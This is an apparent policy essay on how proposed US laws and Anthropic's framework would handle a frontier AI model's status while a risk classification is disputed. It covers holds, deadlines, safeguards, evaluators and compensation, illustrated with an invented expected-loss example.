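The newest plan would add a delay whether or not a model's risk classification is disputed. In November, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Nobody would have to prove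 that the model was dangerous, and the wait need not delay sales because it covers only one use inside the company. Amodei calls the plan an early outline, so lawmakers would still have to turn it into a procedure.

| Proposal | Who decides | Burden of proof | Model's status during review | Length of a hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security, then the D.C. Circuit | Not assigned | Order stays in force while the Secretary reconsiders; not specified for the court stage | No limit |
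| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce, then a federal trial court | On the Secretary at the hearing; not assigned in court | Order stays in force | 45 days, then 90, renewable |
| Anthropic's framework | An agency or a court, depending on the option | Not assigned | An emergency order ends unless a court upholds it in time; not specified for other orders | Not set |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal court | On the Commerce Department | On sale until the court acts | 45 days |

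### Five rules applied to one dispute

The proposals draw on five simpler rules for a model's interim status. The table below applies each rule to the invented model from the expected-loss example, in a 60-day dispute. As before, a full hold costs $300 million, a wrongful release causes $1 billion in expected harm, and safeguards costing $30 million remove 90% of that harm. For staged access, suppose vetted customers account for 40% of the model's value and restricting access to them removes 95% of the harm.

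| Rule | Loss if the classification is wrong | Loss if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Release until the classification is upheld | $0 | $1 billion |
| Hold until it is overturned | $300 million | $0 |
| Precautionary safeguards | $30 million | $100 million |
| Staged access | $180 million | $50 million |
| Hold that lapses on day 15 unless the regulator justifies it | $75 million, or $300 million if the reviewer wrongly extends it | $0, or $750 million if the regulator misses the deadline |

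Anthropic's draft bill would **allow release until the classification is upheld**. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, defends this rule by arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs a guard against abuse. The Fable 5 order makes his concern understandable.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that frontier AI could do irreversible damage, so the model should be taken offline before the dispute is heard. Cimino compares Anthropic's draft bill to workplace safety law, where the government asks a court to act on urgent dangers. Mowshowitz points out that a judge in those cases can issue a temporary order without first hearing from the employer. If the draft worked that way, a dangerous model might stay online for only a day, but it could stay online for weeks if the judge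 had to hear both sides and decide every technical question afresh. Cimino accepts that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used".

**Hold until overturned.** The argument for this rule is that a mistaken hold, unlike an attack, can be reversed. The AI Kill Switch Act is the nearest example, since its orders have no end date. Mowshowitz also wants the model taken down first, but he would allow a quick court challenge, which is closer to a hold with a deadline.

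An open-ended hold gives the regulator little reason to hurry and gives competitors a reason to raise doubts just before a launch. Supporters can answer that a narrow trigger, like the one in the Kill Switch Act, prevents this. But when the danger is people misusing the model, that trigger generally leaves the public unprotected until someone has done serious harm.

**Precautionary safeguards** let customers keep using the model while giving the public most of the protection. Anthropic and OpenAI chose this approach for their own models in 2025, and the EU's rule that duties continue during a dispute has a similar effect. The two sides may still disagree about whether the safeguards work.

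Under the FRONTIER Act, an order can apply only while specified safeguards are missing, so the developer can restore sales by installing them. This gives the developer a clear target, but the safeguards may not withstand the next jailbreak, so someone outside the company would still need to attack them before sales resumed.

**Staged access** lets defenders use the model to repair software before attackers get the same tool. The US government has favoured this approach in its request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 and in the executive order's plan for trusted partners. But early access is also a commercial advantage, and the companies left out may be small or foreign. Vetting can also fail, and officials who looked into one of Anthropic's partners suspected that it had.

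Published criteria and a right to apply would make the list fairer. An end date would also matter, because a developer earning good money from vetted customers has less reason to press for a decision, and a regulator seeing no incidents among them has little reason to hurry.

**A hold that lapses.** The hold ends if the regulator misses its deadline, which makes sense because the regulator controls how fast it works. The FRONTIER Act uses this rule for provisional orders, and Anthropic's framework includes it as an option for emergencies. However, a dangerous model could go back on sale because an understaffed office missed the deadline. In the example, moving the deadline from day 15 to day 45 would cut the loss from a missed deadline from $750 million to $250 million, but raise the loss from a mistaken hold from $75 million to $225 million.

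Requiring precautionary safeguards on the model when the hold lapses would be a better fix than a longer deadline. It would reduce the cost of a missed deadline on day 15 from $750 million to $75 million. The law could also pause the deadline while a developer withholds test results.

### Evaluators, panels and secret evidence

A hold will last longer if the regulator knows nothing about the model when the dispute begins. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to retain a licensed evaluator who could see their unredacted records at any time. If the evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The requirement to retain an evaluator would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over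 three years. A smaller developer might have to find an evaluator in the middle of a dispute.

The developer would choose the evaluator, which gives the evaluator a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's framework suggests that agencies could assign highly rated evaluators at random and a common industry fund could pay them. Its draft bill is much weaker because it would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Hashim, expects them to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits.

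The FRONTIER Act also creates the opposite pressure. An evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. It might therefore report doubtful dangers to protect itself, so a second opinion would be useful.

The bill's expert panels would advise on evaluators' licences and have no stated role in emergency orders. Lawmakers could add a standing technical panel of three for disputes. Each side would pick one member, and a lottery would pick the third from a list of experts. The panel would have two weeks to answer a narrow question, such as whether a jailbreak unlocks an ability that weaker models lack. The blind test that Mowshowitz proposed for the Fable 5 bypass would suit such questions well.

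A judge could then rely on the panel for the technical facts and concentrate on the law. The main difficulty would be finding experts with no ties to the few companies that build frontier models. Lawmakers could accept experts who disclose their ties, but bar them from cases involving their employers or funders.

The FRONTIER Act's hearing rule entitles a developer to all the information behind an order, with no exception for classified material. An agency might therefore leave its best evidence out of the case to avoid disclosing it. The AI Kill Switch Act gives the developer no right to see any evidence.

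A compromise would let a few employees or lawyers with security clearances see the full reasons. Everyone else would get a summary that named the danger and the conditions for lifting the order. The cleared staff could not discuss the details with colleagues who might know the model better, including foreign researchers, so the panel should see the same evidence and be sceptical of any claim that the developer had no real chance to answer.

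### Paying for a mistake

Neither House bill would compensate a developer or its customers for a wrongful hold, or require the government to post a bond, as private parties usually must when they obtain an injunction. Full compensation could deter a poorly funded agency from imposing holds, and it could also fail to cover the most common cases. After a settlement like the one over Fable 5, nobody would be entitled to payment because there would be no ruling that the hold was wrongful.

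A more modest scheme could pay only for delay. If the panel eventually found the evidence inadequate, the developer in the example would get $5 million for each day of the hold after the first 15. It would then recover $225 million of the $300 million it lost to a mistaken 60-day hold. Because payment would depend on the panel's finding, a developer could settle without giving up its claim. A levy on large developers could fund the payments, and part of the money should go to customers who had to rebuild their products around another model.

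People harmed by a wrongful release also need a way to get compensation. The FRONTIER Act would make this harder in one respect, by protecting licensed evaluators from lawsuits over catastrophes except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Victims would usually have to sue the developer or the attacker instead.

Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported on a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier to sue developers for damages. Amodei has argued that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). The same principle should apply to interim rulings, so a developer that persuades a judge to let its model back on sale should remain liable for harm caused by its own carelessness.

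### Open weights and use inside the company

Hosted models and open weights need different interim rules. A hold that expires at a deadline makes sense for a model on the developer's servers, because the regulator can issue another order if new evidence appears. With open weights, the developer could publish them as soon as the hold expired, and a new order would come too late. The law could let the hosted service return at the deadline but keep the weights private until a panel or court had ruled.

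The FRONTIER Act would allow this, since an order can cover a particular channel of access. An order also extends to modified versions of the restricted model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them, so it would do little about a stranger who had already downloaded a copy.

Open-weight developers could fairly object that publishing weights is their whole business and that some of them have no service to sell while they wait. They have the best claim to a fast decision and to compensation for delay, but a release would still be just as hard to reverse.

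A hold on public sales also does not reduce risks inside a company, including break-ins during testing like those of 2026. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict internal use and even development. A carelessly written order could stop the tests that would settle the dispute, so any order should expressly allow evaluation on isolated computers.

Using the disputed model to build its successor may do nothing to resolve the classification, and it could produce a more dangerous model before the dispute is over. Amodei's proposed wait would address this without a finding against the model, and a regulator could extend the wait while a dispute continued. Outsiders would find the wait hard to enforce, because a company's researchers can run a model without any customer noticing. An embedded evaluator with access to internal usage records would be much more likely to catch a breach.
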